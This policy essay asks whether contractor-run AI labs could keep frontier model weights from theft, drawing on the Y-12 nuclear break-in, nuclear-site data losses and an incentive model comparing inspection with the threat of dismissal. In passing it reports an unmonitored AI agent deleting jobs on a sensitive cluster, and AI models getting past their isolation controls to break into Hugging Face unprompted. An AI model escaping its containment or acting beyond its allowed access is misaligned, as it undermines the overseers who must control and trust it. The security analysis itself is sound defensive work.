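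None of this shows that the threat of replacement had no effect. Y-12 might have had more broken cameras, or an earlier break-in, if its operator had felt safe in its contract. Cases where the threat worked are also less likely to be studied, because Congress holds hearings when security fails, but nobody investigates when a worried manager gets a camera fixed in time. Measuring deterrence would require comparing many sites with different contract terms, but in 2014 only four NNSA sites held the most sensitive category of nuclear material.

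Pantex allows a limited comparison with Y-12. Babcock & Wilcox led the operating team at both plants, with Bechtel as a partner, and both contracts were up for competition. But Pantex ranked its cameras as critical and repaired them quickly, and its operator, unlike Y-12's, needed federal approval before it could use a substitute for broken equipment. The plants also faced much the same threat, so the difference in security probably came from local rules and federal supervision. That counts in favour of binding requirements, although the plants differed in other ways and no one is known to have tested Pantex's fences as the protesters tested Y-12's.

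It is also unclear how far the government punished the operator for the break-in. Babcock & Wilcox lost the job of running two plants it had run for 12 years, but officials said the break-in did not decide the award, and the contract had been open to competition before the break-in happened. The break-in may have mattered more than officials said, because an agency that expects a losing bidder to challenge its decision has good reason to stress its published criteria. Bechtel belonged to the team that failed and still went on to lead the next one. A future operator could reasonably conclude that a serious lapse would reduce its chances of winning another contract but not eliminate them.

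The guard company is a clearer example, because NNSA expressed "grave concerns" about the company's work and removed it within two months. That was possible partly because another contractor already on the site could take over the guards. An AI sponsor might keep a similar option by giving custody of the weights to a separate company that it could replace without disturbing the research.

Y-12 also shows the risk of having one company run a site and another guard it. Before the break-in, the guard company had raised many concerns about the new security equipment and had recommended delaying some of it. The operator's project manager decided that many of these concerns could wait. Richard Meserve, a former head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who reviewed the department's security, told Congress that each company could blame the other. If a separate custodian guarded the weights, the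 contract would have to specify who settles disagreements between the custodian and the researchers.

### Whether the rules and inspections failed

Y-12 had plenty of security rules. The inspector general's findings show several ways in which they failed to control what happened.

| What went wrong | What the rules said | Why it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed camera stayed broken for about six months | The department required repairs to critical equipment to begin within 24 hours | Y-12 did not rank cameras as critical, and NNSA's own policy set no time limit |
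| An officer checked the alarms with a movable camera | Officers could use only fixed cameras, or movable ones locked in place | Guard officials thought movable cameras were acceptable |
| Supervisors sent guards to the scene by mobile phone | The encrypted radio was the main channel | NNSA's policy did not clearly repeat this rule |
| A detection feature was not working | The site had to test its equipment periodically | Testers checked only that a device sent a signal |

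NNSA was partly responsible for the weakness of the rule on repairs. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014) describes how the department and NNSA changed their approach between 2009 and 2012, after complaints that oversight was expensive and interfered with the work. NNSA replaced the department's security directives with its own policies, which gave contractors more freedom to accept risks. The department and NNSA also cut back on inspections and relied more on contractors to assess themselves. Officials later said some of these changes contributed to the break-in.

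Officials and contractors told GAO that some of the changes had helped control costs and raise productivity, and NNSA found possible savings of $53 million when it reviewed its sites. But NNSA had few figures to show what it had gained, and some officials thought the reviews had recommended cutting critical guard posts.

Pressure to loosen oversight continued until shortly before the break-in. In February 2012 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that security at the weapons laboratories no longer needed "special attention". In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have reduced the Energy Department's authority over NNSA. An AI sponsor could expect similar pressure after a few years without a known theft, particularly if researchers blamed security for delays.

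A full inspection by Podonsky's office in 2008, which included mock attacks, found serious problems at Y-12. The operator made corrections, and NNSA confirmed that the operator had closed all the findings, including those on cameras. Podonsky testified that conditions got worse in 2010 and 2011, and that the break-in might not have happened if the site had kept up the repairs.

An inspector can easily confirm that a camera works today, but keeping it working takes a budget, enough technicians and someone who checks again next year. Finan said that officials had often treated findings as a checklist, closing each one as quickly as they could. At an AI lab, the operator might remove 200 people's access to the weights after an inspection and then restore it over the following year, one urgent request at a time. The sponsor could guard against this by leaving a finding open until the fix had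 passed a second, unannounced test.

Inspections can also be falsely reassuring. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, the same office assessed Y-12 and concluded that its systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general pointed out that the assessment covered only the alarm system. The conclusion may well have been right, since the alarms did go off, but an alarm is of little use if nobody responds to it. A test at an AI lab would have the same flaw if it measured whether the software flagged a large transfer but not whether anyone on duty stopped it.

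NNSA's site office at Y-12 based its quarterly reports to headquarters on the contractors' own assessments, and NNSA used those reports to give Y-12 high ratings. Similarly, in 2008 both Lawrence Livermore and the federal managers on site gave the laboratory's security passing marks. Podonsky's office then tested it independently and gave it the lowest possible rating for its guards and its protection of classified material. Two sites are a small sample, but both suggest that federal staff who rely on an operator's reports add little to them.

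Even independent tests can leak. The inspector general reported in 2004 that two Y-12 guards had been allowed to see computer simulations of the scenarios before a test, and heard of similar problems at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s. The test found in the patrol vehicle in 2012 had been emailed for comment without detailed instructions on keeping it secret. To get a fair result, a cyber team testing an AI lab would have to tell very few people there what it planned to do.

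The rules at Y-12 needed some repair, but the larger problem was that people in authority knew about faults and tolerated them. More detailed requirements alone would not have fixed that. A repair deadline might have, if missing it automatically passed the decision to keep operating to someone outside the site office. For example, a named official at headquarters could have taken over that decision if a critical camera was still broken after 24 hours.

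### Security after the break-in

Most of the visible repairs happened quickly, while the old operator was still in place. Officials reclassified the cameras as critical within 24 hours. Six weeks after the break-in, the operator said it had restored all critical equipment, retrained the guards and greatly reduced the number of daily alarms (Huotari 2012, *B&W Y-12 says it has made compelling case to keep contract*). The operator was trying to keep its contract at the time, but Poneman gave Congress a similar account. He testified that by March 2013 the average camera repair at Y-12 took 6.5 hours.

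Replacing the operator cannot explain these improvements, because the new operator arrived more than a year later. Other possible causes are the threat to the existing operator, the security expertise NNSA had brought in from Pantex, and the embarrassment of everyone involved. NNSA also removed or reassigned officials at headquarters and at the site, and the companies removed senior managers. A single case cannot show how much each of these contributed.

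Other weaknesses lasted into the old operator's final months. On 9 June 2014, three weeks before the handover, someone found a bag containing an enriched uranium plate in an unauthorised storage area.

The early record of the new operator was mixed at best. Jacobson (2015), in *NNSA Concerned With Y-12 'Operational Excellence Plan,' Report Says*, lists incidents from around the time of the change:

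- Less than a month after the discovery of the plate, staff found two misplaced pellets of highly enriched uranium.
- On 21 July, workers found classified parts that the plant was about to throw away as unclassified waste.
- In the same month, Y-12 mixed classified and unclassified waste. Investigators decided that this had happened before, and the plant suspended waste shipments off the site.

The senior federal manager at the site saw "a cultural undercurrent of complacency" that went back at least to July 2013. In November 2014 his office worried that the new operator's improvement plan had not produced faster results and that its managers had not reacted urgently enough to some events. A working group at the plant suggested that the scale of recent changes and the retirement of many experienced workers might have contributed to the incidents.

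That suggestion matters for the case for replacement. Changing operators can itself weaken security for a while, because experienced staff leave and new managers reorganize. But a new operator may also find more problems because it looks harder, and six months is a short time to change a plant with thousands of workers. A list of incidents is also a poor measure of security. Identical mock attacks before and after the handover would provide much better evidence, but the government publishes few details of such tests.

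POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* reports that an audit a year after the handover found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrading its physical security but still had no comprehensive way to manage and integrate its security and access control systems. The problem predated the handover, since the inspector general had recommended in June 2004 that the department integrate such systems, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). NNSA blamed a lack of money for the limits of its later upgrades. If that was the reason, no operator could have solved the problem alone.

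The government's own reforms were also uneven. GAO found that NNSA had begun to restore the department's security directives, started and then dropped an inspection programme, and reorganised its headquarters security office twice. It did this without the overall plan that Finan's review had asked for. Some of NNSA's own officials called the period "chaotic" or "dysfunctional". GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2017) describes how Congress then required the Secretary of Energy to report on security at sites with key quantities of nuclear material and to certify that they met the department's standards. A senior official therefore had to vouch for the security of each site, which had not been the case in 2012.

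### From a uranium store to a computing cluster

The case is most useful for understanding how an operator and its sponsor behave. An AI lab would also have deadlines, officials who preferred not to interfere and a backlog of unrepaired software. It would use stopgaps too. If the lab could not close a weak connection to the cluster without stopping a training run, an engineer might promise to watch the traffic until the run ended. Stopgaps could become permanent at Y-12, so the sponsor of an AI lab would be wise to give each one an expiry date and have a federal official approve any extension.

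Finan also noticed that Y-12 had prepared for a large terrorist attack and mistakenly assumed that anyone who could stop terrorists could stop a protest. A lab that concentrated on defending against the most capable states (SL5) might likewise neglect a former employee whose password still worked. It would need to test its defences against simple attacks as well as sophisticated ones.

The break-in is much weaker evidence of whether any of these measures could stop a skilled thief. The protesters carried bolt cutters, had no wish to hide, and waited for the guards. They were closer to the amateurs that RAND's SL1 is meant to stop than to the state agencies that would want frontier weights. Their success shows that Y-12's defences were poor that night, but good maintenance and alert guards would not be enough against a foreign intelligence service that had spent a year studying the site.

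The protesters also made the security failure impossible to deny. NNSA sent its show-cause notice 13 days after the break-in because walls had been painted, fences had been cut and three people were in custody. Someone who copied model weights would leave no such evidence, and the operator might keep receiving good performance ratings.

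## Whether the government would notice that weights had been stolen

How well the threat of dismissal works depends on how likely someone is to discover a theft, and how soon. Nuclear sites have decades of practice at noticing when something is missing, but most of that practice does not carry over to files, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

### Missing uranium and copied weights

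A uranium plant can detect theft by checking its inventory. Staff weigh the material, seal the containers, record each transfer and regularly compare the records with the material on hand. Radiation detectors at the exits screen people and vehicles. The counts are sometimes wrong because uranium sticks to pipes and workers misplace things, like the enriched uranium plate that turned up in a bag at Y-12 in 2014. But stealing uranium removes it from the plant, so a careful count should eventually reveal the theft of ten kilograms.

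A thief would copy the model weights, so none of the lab's files would be missing. The evidence would be in the logs, which record who read a file and what left the network. Logs help only if the lab kept them and somebody reads them, and an intruder with administrator access may be able to alter them.

A uranium thief, or an accomplice, also has to come to the site and may meet a guard. Someone who copies weights over a network may be in a country that will not extradite them. Police can sometimes recover stolen uranium before anyone uses it, but they cannot recover a copied file. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5 protection, adds in the talk *Security* that anyone who holds the weights can remove the developer's safety training.

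Blame is also harder to assign. When protesters cut a fence, the company responsible for the fence has to answer for it. If a spy gets in through a flaw in software the lab bought, the operator can blame the supplier, and may be partly right.

The defender's main advantage is the size of the weights. If a lab's outgoing connections could carry only one megabyte a second in total, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, and someone might notice before it finished. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights, including caps on outgoing traffic, approval by two people for access, and central monitoring for unusual behaviour. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders cannot tell how well they work. A traffic cap also would not slow a thief who can reach the machines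 in person.

A thief might not need to read the file immediately. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report, describes the worry that states collect encrypted data now to decrypt it later. A lab that lost an encrypted copy of its weights might record the incident as harmless and learn years later that it was not. This matters less for weights than for diplomatic secrets, because weights lose value quickly as newer models overtake them.

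### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways in which someone could steal the weights of a model, in nine groups.

| Type of attack | Routes | General idea |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in the lab's software |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Misusing a real user's login |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeating the system that decides who may enter |
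| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a copy or an entrance with weaker protection |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacking the AI software, or imitating a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching isolated machines |
| Physical access | 7 | Getting to the equipment, by stealth or by force |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a supplier of software, equipment or services |
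| Human intelligence | 5 | Recruiting, pressuring or planting people |

Only two of the 38 attack types, an armed break-in and a military takeover, would be about as obvious as the protesters at Y-12. Most of the others work best if nobody notices. Good protection against one type does little against the rest, so an operator could have an excellent record on passwords and still lose the weights through a supplier.

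RAND found evidence that real attackers had used the vast majority of the listed attack routes. Eight of the routes are probably beyond amateurs and criminals but feasible for states. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, and they agreed that insiders are a significant risk. They disagreed much more about spies, suppliers and physical access, and about what the most capable states can do. AI agents with access inside a lab are also insiders, of a kind the nuclear sites never had to guard against.

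RAND warns that public cases are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. Most intrusions by the most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public.

That second observation is partly reassuring for a sponsor. The experts could describe those attacks only because somebody in government had found out about them, so the sponsor may be much more likely than journalists to learn of a theft. But nobody can count the attacks that even the intelligence agencies missed, so the true rate of discovery is unknown.

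### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a frontier model. The known losses are leaks. RAND counts two, a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both became known because someone posted the files for others to download, which an intelligence service would have no reason to do.

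The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened, particularly since the defences are weak. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, well short of what would stop a capable state. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic says in its own document that its protections are not meant to cover state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

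A smaller incident at Anthropic, in which nobody took any weights, gives an idea of how a lab finds out that something has gone wrong. In April 2026 the company learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a digital key and were using its models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and the company found out through an outside tip. It then closed off the access within 90 minutes.

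In another case, an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. Nobody was monitoring the agent, and staff noticed because the jobs were missing. If it had copied something instead, there would have been no missing jobs to alert them. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but cannot confirm this because it has no record of what the agent did.

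Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. For eleven months, a setting on the platforms that Anthropic's outside contractors used turned off both the filters against biological weapons work and the record of what those filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist. A similar fault in the logs for a weights server could hide a theft, because there might be no other record to search.

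A victim can sometimes detect an attack but not identify the attacker. Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, announced in July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). A foreign government that stole weights would be much less likely to disclose its role.

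#### Judging by what a rival can do

The government might also infer a theft from a rival's sudden progress. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino estimate that China's AI developers are about seven to eight months behind the American frontier, and they want the intelligence agencies to track the gap more closely. If a Chinese lab suddenly closed that gap, officials would want to know how it had done so.

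The government would have trouble proving whether weights had been stolen, because a rival can also catch up through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. In September 2026, three federal security agencies said that six Chinese AI companies had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). RAND counts distillation among its 38 routes to stealing weights, but it produces an imitation, and the original file never leaves the lab. Distillation is also easier to notice than theft of the file, because the rival's questions have to pass through the developer's own service.

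A rival may also have learned better methods, from its own research or from somebody else's. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's study of weights, cites an estimate that each year between 2012 and 2023, better methods roughly tripled what a given amount of computing power could achieve. A company that learned a year's worth of new methods could therefore match an old result with about a third of the computing power. These methods can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. If an operator were accused of losing the weights on the evidence of a rival's progress, it could offer several other explanations for that progress, and some would often be plausible.

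If the thief sold access to the stolen model, the sponsor could compare its answers with those of the original, and a close match would be strong evidence of theft. The sponsor couldn't make this comparison if a state stole the model and used it only inside its own agencies.

### Three digital losses at nuclear sites

The contractor-run nuclear sites have also lost digital information, and those losses resemble the theft of weights more than a break-in with bolt cutters does.

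#### Los Alamos, 2006

Jessica Quintana archived classified documents for a subcontractor at Los Alamos. On 27 July 2006 she printed some of them, copied others to a thumb drive and took everything home in a backpack, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Contractor Pleads Guilty to Removing Classified Information*. She said she wanted to catch up on her scanning.

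Local police, not the laboratory, discovered the loss 82 days later, when they searched the trailer on 17 October during a drug raid. Early accounts mentioned only three storage devices, but the Los Angeles Times' *Breach at lab called significant* reported that police had also found copies of classified documents. The eventual count was more than 1,000 pages, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Nuclear Laboratory Fined $3 Million for Lab Breach*. Without the raid, the files might have stayed in the trailer for years.

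The punishment was complicated because the laboratory had just changed hands. The University of California had run it until June 2006, and the consortium that took over, which included the university, had been in charge for less than two months when the files left. Physics Today's *DOE fines LANL managers* (2007) reports that in July 2007 the Department of Energy proposed a $3 million penalty for the university, ten times the $300,000 it proposed for the consortium.

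The university objected that it was no longer the main manager and that a subcontractor's employee had taken the files. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) rejected these objections, and its *Final Notice of Violation* (2007) held the university liable for breaking the rules on classified material while it was the operator. In December the university settled, agreeing to pay $2.8 million, accept responsibility and drop its request for court review (NNSA, 2007).

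The case shows that the government can hold an operator responsible for a subcontractor's employee and for weaknesses it leaves to its successor. Both powers would be useful at an AI lab, where a theft might be discovered after a new operator had taken over. But the consortium's $300,000 penalty was less than half a percent of its fees for 2008, and it kept the contract.

#### Oak Ridge, 2011

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a research site near Y-12 in Tennessee, has a different operator, UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle. On 7 April 2011 several hundred employees received an email about benefits that appeared to come from the personnel department. Fifty-seven of them clicked on the link, which exploited a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed in its web browser.

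Staff discovered the intrusion four days later, when they noticed data leaving a server. They cleaned that server, but on 15 April malicious software that had lain dormant on other servers became active. The laboratory then disconnected from the internet. Officials said the intruders had taken only a few megabytes.

The staff acted quickly against a skilled attacker, which makes this the best of the three cases for the view that labs can notice a theft. A frontier model's weights would be hundreds of thousands of times larger than what the intruders took, so equally alert staff would have a good chance of noticing the theft. The dormant software is less encouraging, because the staff could easily have believed after the first clean-up that the problem was over. UT-Battelle kept its contract and was still running the laboratory more than a decade later, and no fine is publicly known.

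#### SharePoint, 2025

In July 2025 hackers attacked organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, two of them working for the state, and traced the first attempts to 7 July. It released fixes on 8 July, but the attackers found ways around them. A Dutch security company, Eye Security, noticed the wider campaign on 18 July. The Department of Energy said the attacks began to affect the department, including NNSA, that same day, but reached only a very small number of systems.

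The operators of the nuclear sites had a good defence against any complaint, because thousands of other organisations used the same flawed Microsoft software and Microsoft's first patch had not worked. No operator is known to have lost a contract or paid a fine over the attacks. A sponsor could still ask whether the operator needed to run the software on its own servers, since the flaws did not affect the cloud version.

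No operator lost its contract over any of the three losses. The theft of a frontier model would be a much larger loss, so a sponsor might well react more strongly to it. Because all three losses were discovered, they don't show how many others at the same sites went undetected.

### How a low chance of discovery weakens the threat

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the chance of discovery matters. An operator that cares only about money takes a precaution if

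r × d × m × F > c

where r is the cut in the yearly risk of theft, d is the chance that someone discovers a theft, m is the chance that the sponsor dismisses the operator after a discovery, F is the future fee the operator would lose, and c is what the precaution costs the operator itself, mostly in missed research goals.

F is five years of the $60.9 million fee available at Y-12 in fiscal year 2012, or $304.5 million. The other numbers are invented for illustration. The precaution cuts the risk of theft by five percentage points (0.05), and the sponsor dismisses the operator after half of the thefts it learns about (0.5).

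| Pressure on the operator | Calculation | Most the operator would spend |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal, if every theft comes to light | 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 × $304.5 million | $7.6 million |
| Dismissal, if one theft in five comes to light | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $304.5 million | $1.5 million |
| The same, but discovery comes three years late | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $121.8 million | $0.6 million |
| Inspection | 0.8 × $10 million | $8 million |

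The third row assumes that the operator has collected three of its five years of fees before anyone discovers the theft. RAND has observed that the best intruders go unnoticed for years, so such a delay is realistic.

In the last row, federal inspectors have an 80% chance of finding the gap, and a finding costs the operator $10 million in lost fee or penalties. The operator faces that risk whether or not anyone steals the weights. A $5 million precaution would be worth taking under inspection, or under a threat of dismissal if every theft were discovered. If only one theft in five were discovered, an operator facing only the threat of dismissal would do better to skip the precaution.

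Outside testers found a gap of this kind at OpenAI in September 2026. Researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code (International Business Times, *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI*, 2026). They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026), so OpenAI learned of the weakness without first suffering a theft.

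#### What would reverse the ranking

Inspection comes out ahead because of the numbers in the table, and some of them are easy to dispute. Starting from the case where one theft in five comes to light, any one of these changes would make the threat of dismissal the stronger incentive:

- The operator stands to lose more than $1.6 billion.
- The precaution cuts the yearly risk of theft by more than 26 percentage points.
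- The inspectors have less than a 15% chance of finding the gap.
- A finding costs the operator less than $1.9 million.

The threat of dismissal could be enough if discovery and dismissal both became more likely. If the sponsor learned of three in four thefts and dismissed the operator in three-quarters of those cases, the threat would be worth about $8.6 million. Raising only the chance of discovery would not be enough, since the threat would be worth $7.6 million even if every theft came to light. Making dismissal certain without improving discovery would also fall short, because it would only double the threat's value from $1.5 million to $3 million.

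The cost of a finding is the weakest of these assumptions. NNSA took $10 million from Y-12's operator only after the break-in, and it waived the $240,000 fine for the same company's mishandling of classified information. At $240,000 a finding, inspection would give the operator an incentive of only $192,000, about an eighth of the incentive from the weak threat of dismissal. For inspection to work as a financial incentive, the sponsor would have to write the $10 million penalty into the contract and then collect it. The sponsor could also order the operator to close the gap, which would make the operator's financial calculations matter less.

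The chance that inspectors find a gap depends on the type of gap. Eighty per cent may be fair for an old copy of the weights on a test server or a list of 300 people with access. For a software flaw that only a foreign intelligence service knows about, 10% would be optimistic, and at 10% the incentive from inspection would be worth $1 million, against $1.5 million for the threat of dismissal. But neither incentive would achieve much in that case, because the operator does not know about the flaw either. The most it can do is isolate the weights so that a single unknown flaw is not enough to steal them, and inspectors can check whether it has done so.

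The size of the loss depends on who the operator is. A weapons contractor would mainly lose its fees. A large AI company might also lose customers and investors if they learned that it had let a foreign state copy the government's best model, and a loss of $1.6 billion would not be extraordinary for such a company. The threat of dismissal, or of the accompanying publicity, could then outweigh inspection even if the chance of discovery were low. This would still depend on the theft becoming public, and the government might prefer to keep it secret.

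A one-half chance of dismissal may be too high, since none of the three digital losses led to a dismissal. If the sponsor dismissed the operator after only one in ten discovered thefts, the threat of dismissal would be worth about $300,000.

Inspection also strengthens the threat of dismissal, because inspectors who look for weaknesses will sometimes find an intruder. If their visits raised the chance of discovering a theft from 0.2 to 0.5, the threat of dismissal would be worth $3.8 million instead of $1.5 million, on top of the $8 million from inspection itself.

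### The operator's reasons not to look

The chance of discovering a theft, treated as fixed so far, depends in practice largely on the operator, which keeps the logs, employs the people who read them and decides what counts as suspicious. An operator that fears dismissal has a reason to keep that chance low.

Suppose that the yearly risk of theft is 10%, and that a better monitoring system would raise the chance of discovery from 0.2 to 0.6. With the same fee and the same odds of dismissal, the new system would raise the operator's expected loss by

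0.10 × 0.4 × 0.5 × $304.5 million = $6.1 million

a year. The sponsor would reimburse the system, but the operator would still be $6.1 million better off without it. Few managers would reason this coldly. They might just keep putting the project off, as Y-12's managers did with the cameras, for reasons that sounded sensible each time.

An operator that discovers a theft and reports it has a one in two chance of being dismissed. If outsiders would discover a hidden theft only one time in five, an operator that hides it has just a one in five chance of dismissal, even if the sponsor dismisses every operator caught hiding one. A stricter dismissal rule could not raise that chance. To make reporting the safer choice, the sponsor would have to dismiss fewer than one in five of the operators that report a theft promptly, or find another penalty for concealment, such as prosecuting the managers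 involved.

This is a problem for the case for replacement, because an operator has the strongest reason to hide a theft if the sponsor would replace it after any theft, however careful it had been. Hiding a theft would be harder than the arithmetic suggests, though, because dozens of engineers might know about it and any of them could talk. A confidential line to the sponsor would make them more likely to report it.

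The sponsor could also avoid relying on the operator to discover a theft by having the logs sent directly to a federal office as the machines produce them, in a form that nobody at the lab can change. Rosen and Covino suggest that the NSA offer AI developers voluntary help with detecting threats. At a lab that the government owns, the sponsor could make accepting this help a condition of the contract. The NSA would also know more than the operator about how to recognize the work of foreign hackers.

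Intelligence from abroad might reveal a theft that did not appear in the logs, for instance if an American agency overheard foreign officials discussing the model. The sponsor might be unable to show this evidence to the operator without endangering its source, which would make a default hard to prove. The sponsor could still terminate the contract for convenience. The operator would lose its future fees, but other bidders might never learn why, so the dismissal would do little to deter lax security by the next operator.

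## Whether written requirements can keep up with attackers

Inspection gives the operator a better incentive than dismissal only if inspectors look for the right weaknesses, and written requirements largely determine what they look for. Attackers can change their methods within days, but officials may take years to revise a rule. The main objection to binding requirements is that an operator could comply with all of them and still lose the weights to a method nobody had thought of when officials wrote the rules.

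### How long revisions take

The government's cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants went out of date. The Department of Homeland Security introduced it in 2009, according to Defense Daily, to help plants comply with federal cyber rules. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that the department had not updated the guidance in more than ten years, although about 3,300 plants were meant to use it.

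The chemical rules were outcome-based, so rigid requirements don't explain this problem. Anderson (2019) told the Senate that the rules consisted of 18 performance standards, and that plants could choose their own methods as long as the department judged the results good enough. Standards that loose can stay the same for a long time, but the people applying them still need to know what currently counts as a good defence. Industrial Cyber's *Protecting the chemical industry from cyber attacks* quotes GAO's warning that inspectors might lack the skills to assess a plant's cyber security. Keeping outcome-based rules up to date therefore depends more on training inspectors than on revising the text.

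The rules for defence contractors show a different kind of delay, in setting up checks on compliance. After years of letting contractors attest to their own compliance, the Department of Defense began building a certification scheme in 2019. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that the department cut the scheme's five levels to three in 2021. Companies at the lowest level would assess themselves every year, some at the middle level would need an outside assessor, and those at the top would need a government-led assessment. In September 2022, GAO still described these assessments as planned.

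Most of the safeguards came from guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had already published. The delay came from setting up a way to check a whole industry. The sponsor of an AI lab would have only one operator to check, so it could probably avoid most of that delay.

Delay also does more harm when attackers are improving quickly, as they were in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during a test of their hacking ability, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face without being told to attack it. An inspector using a year-old checklist might well have approved those controls. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools sooner than defenders, who often need evaluations and approvals first.

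### Urgent orders

Officials can move much faster when they order one specific action. In March 2021, Microsoft reported that attackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email servers. GAO notes that by 3 March the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had issued a binding order for federal civilian agencies to update the software or disconnect it. The order came within three days of Microsoft's report, but too late to protect anyone the attackers had already reached.

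The National Security Agency's December 2026 call for faster adoption of new encryption is weaker evidence that written requirements can change quickly. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency pressed the owners and suppliers of national security systems to adopt algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. It told them to list the encryption they use now and to plan for equipment that nobody can update. But the agency only urged these steps, and the binding dates come from elsewhere. New purchases for national security systems must use the new algorithms from 1 January 2027, and an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for the whole federal switch from 2035 to 2030.

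The government issued a warning quickly and cut five years from a deadline, but the shift to quantum-resistant encryption will still take years. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the advisory's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. An AI lab would have the same problem, because its sponsor could change a clause in a month but not the chips in a finished data centre.

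The episode also shows the danger of naming a particular technology in a rule. Otto reports that Anthropic had just disclosed a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new algorithms, although it was not a practical break. On 5 December a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in current encryption that it said did not affect the newer standards. If the new algorithms failed, the sponsor would face an awkward amendment to any contract that simply named them, though they may well last for decades. It would be safer to require the operator to know where it uses each algorithm and to be able to replace any of them within a set time, such as 90 days.

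### How well the nuclear sites follow their cyber rules

An up-to-date rule does little good if the operator ignores it. In its 2022 review, GAO checked documents from the seven contractors that run NNSA's eight sites against six basic practices for managing cyber risk. It looked only at ordinary computer systems, including those used to design weapons.

| Practice | Contractors that fully met it | How the others did |
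|---|---|---|
| Assign roles and responsibilities | 2 of 7 | Four met most of it, one about half |
| Keep a strategy for managing cyber risk | 4 of 7 | Two met most of it, one about half |
| Keep policies and plans for the cyber programme | 7 of 7 | |
| Assess risks across the whole site | 7 of 7 | |
| List safeguards that several systems can share | 7 of 7 | |
| Keep a strategy for continuous monitoring | 0 of 7 | Four met most of it, one about half, two less than half |

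The last row, on monitoring strategies, would worry the sponsor of an AI lab most, because a copied file leaves traces mainly in the logs. A monitoring strategy sets out how often the site checks each safeguard and who receives the results. The contractors at Kansas City and the Nevada site thought their status reports and other paperwork amounted to a strategy, but those documents did not say how often anyone had to check. Nevada's representatives first told GAO that they had no plans to write a strategy, but changed their minds after reading a draft of GAO's report, which is a small piece of evidence that outside review works.

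Some of the other gaps were basic. Kansas City had not made any person or group responsible for overseeing cyber risk. The contractor at Savannah River had not updated the site's 2016 strategy for more than five years, although federal guidance called for a yearly review.

Suppliers were another weak point. NNSA's rules required the contractors to oversee their subcontractors' cyber security, but three of the seven did not believe this was part of their contract. In May 2021 criminals attacked one subcontractor, Sol Oriens, and according to press reports, invoices for NNSA contracts became public. An AI lab operator that misread its duties the same way could leave a supplier's access to the cluster unchecked.

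GAO scored documents and did not try to break in. A site might have excellent engineers watching its network despite a poor monitoring strategy, or be easy to steal from despite perfect paperwork. The review is better evidence of whether operators follow written rules than of whether those rules keep attackers out.

#### The sponsor's own rules

NNSA, which sets these rules, was late too. Its main cyber security directive dated from July 2017, and its own policy required a review every three years. NNSA first expected to issue a new version by December 2020, then by the middle of 2021, by December 2021 and by June 2022. It blamed a long internal approval process and changes among the officials involved. GAO later recorded the date moving to April 2023, October 2023 and finally 29 December 2024.

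GAO had made nine recommendations, and it reported that NNSA had not fully carried out any of them by May 2023. By July 2024 GAO had closed three, and the other six were all waiting at least partly for the new directive.

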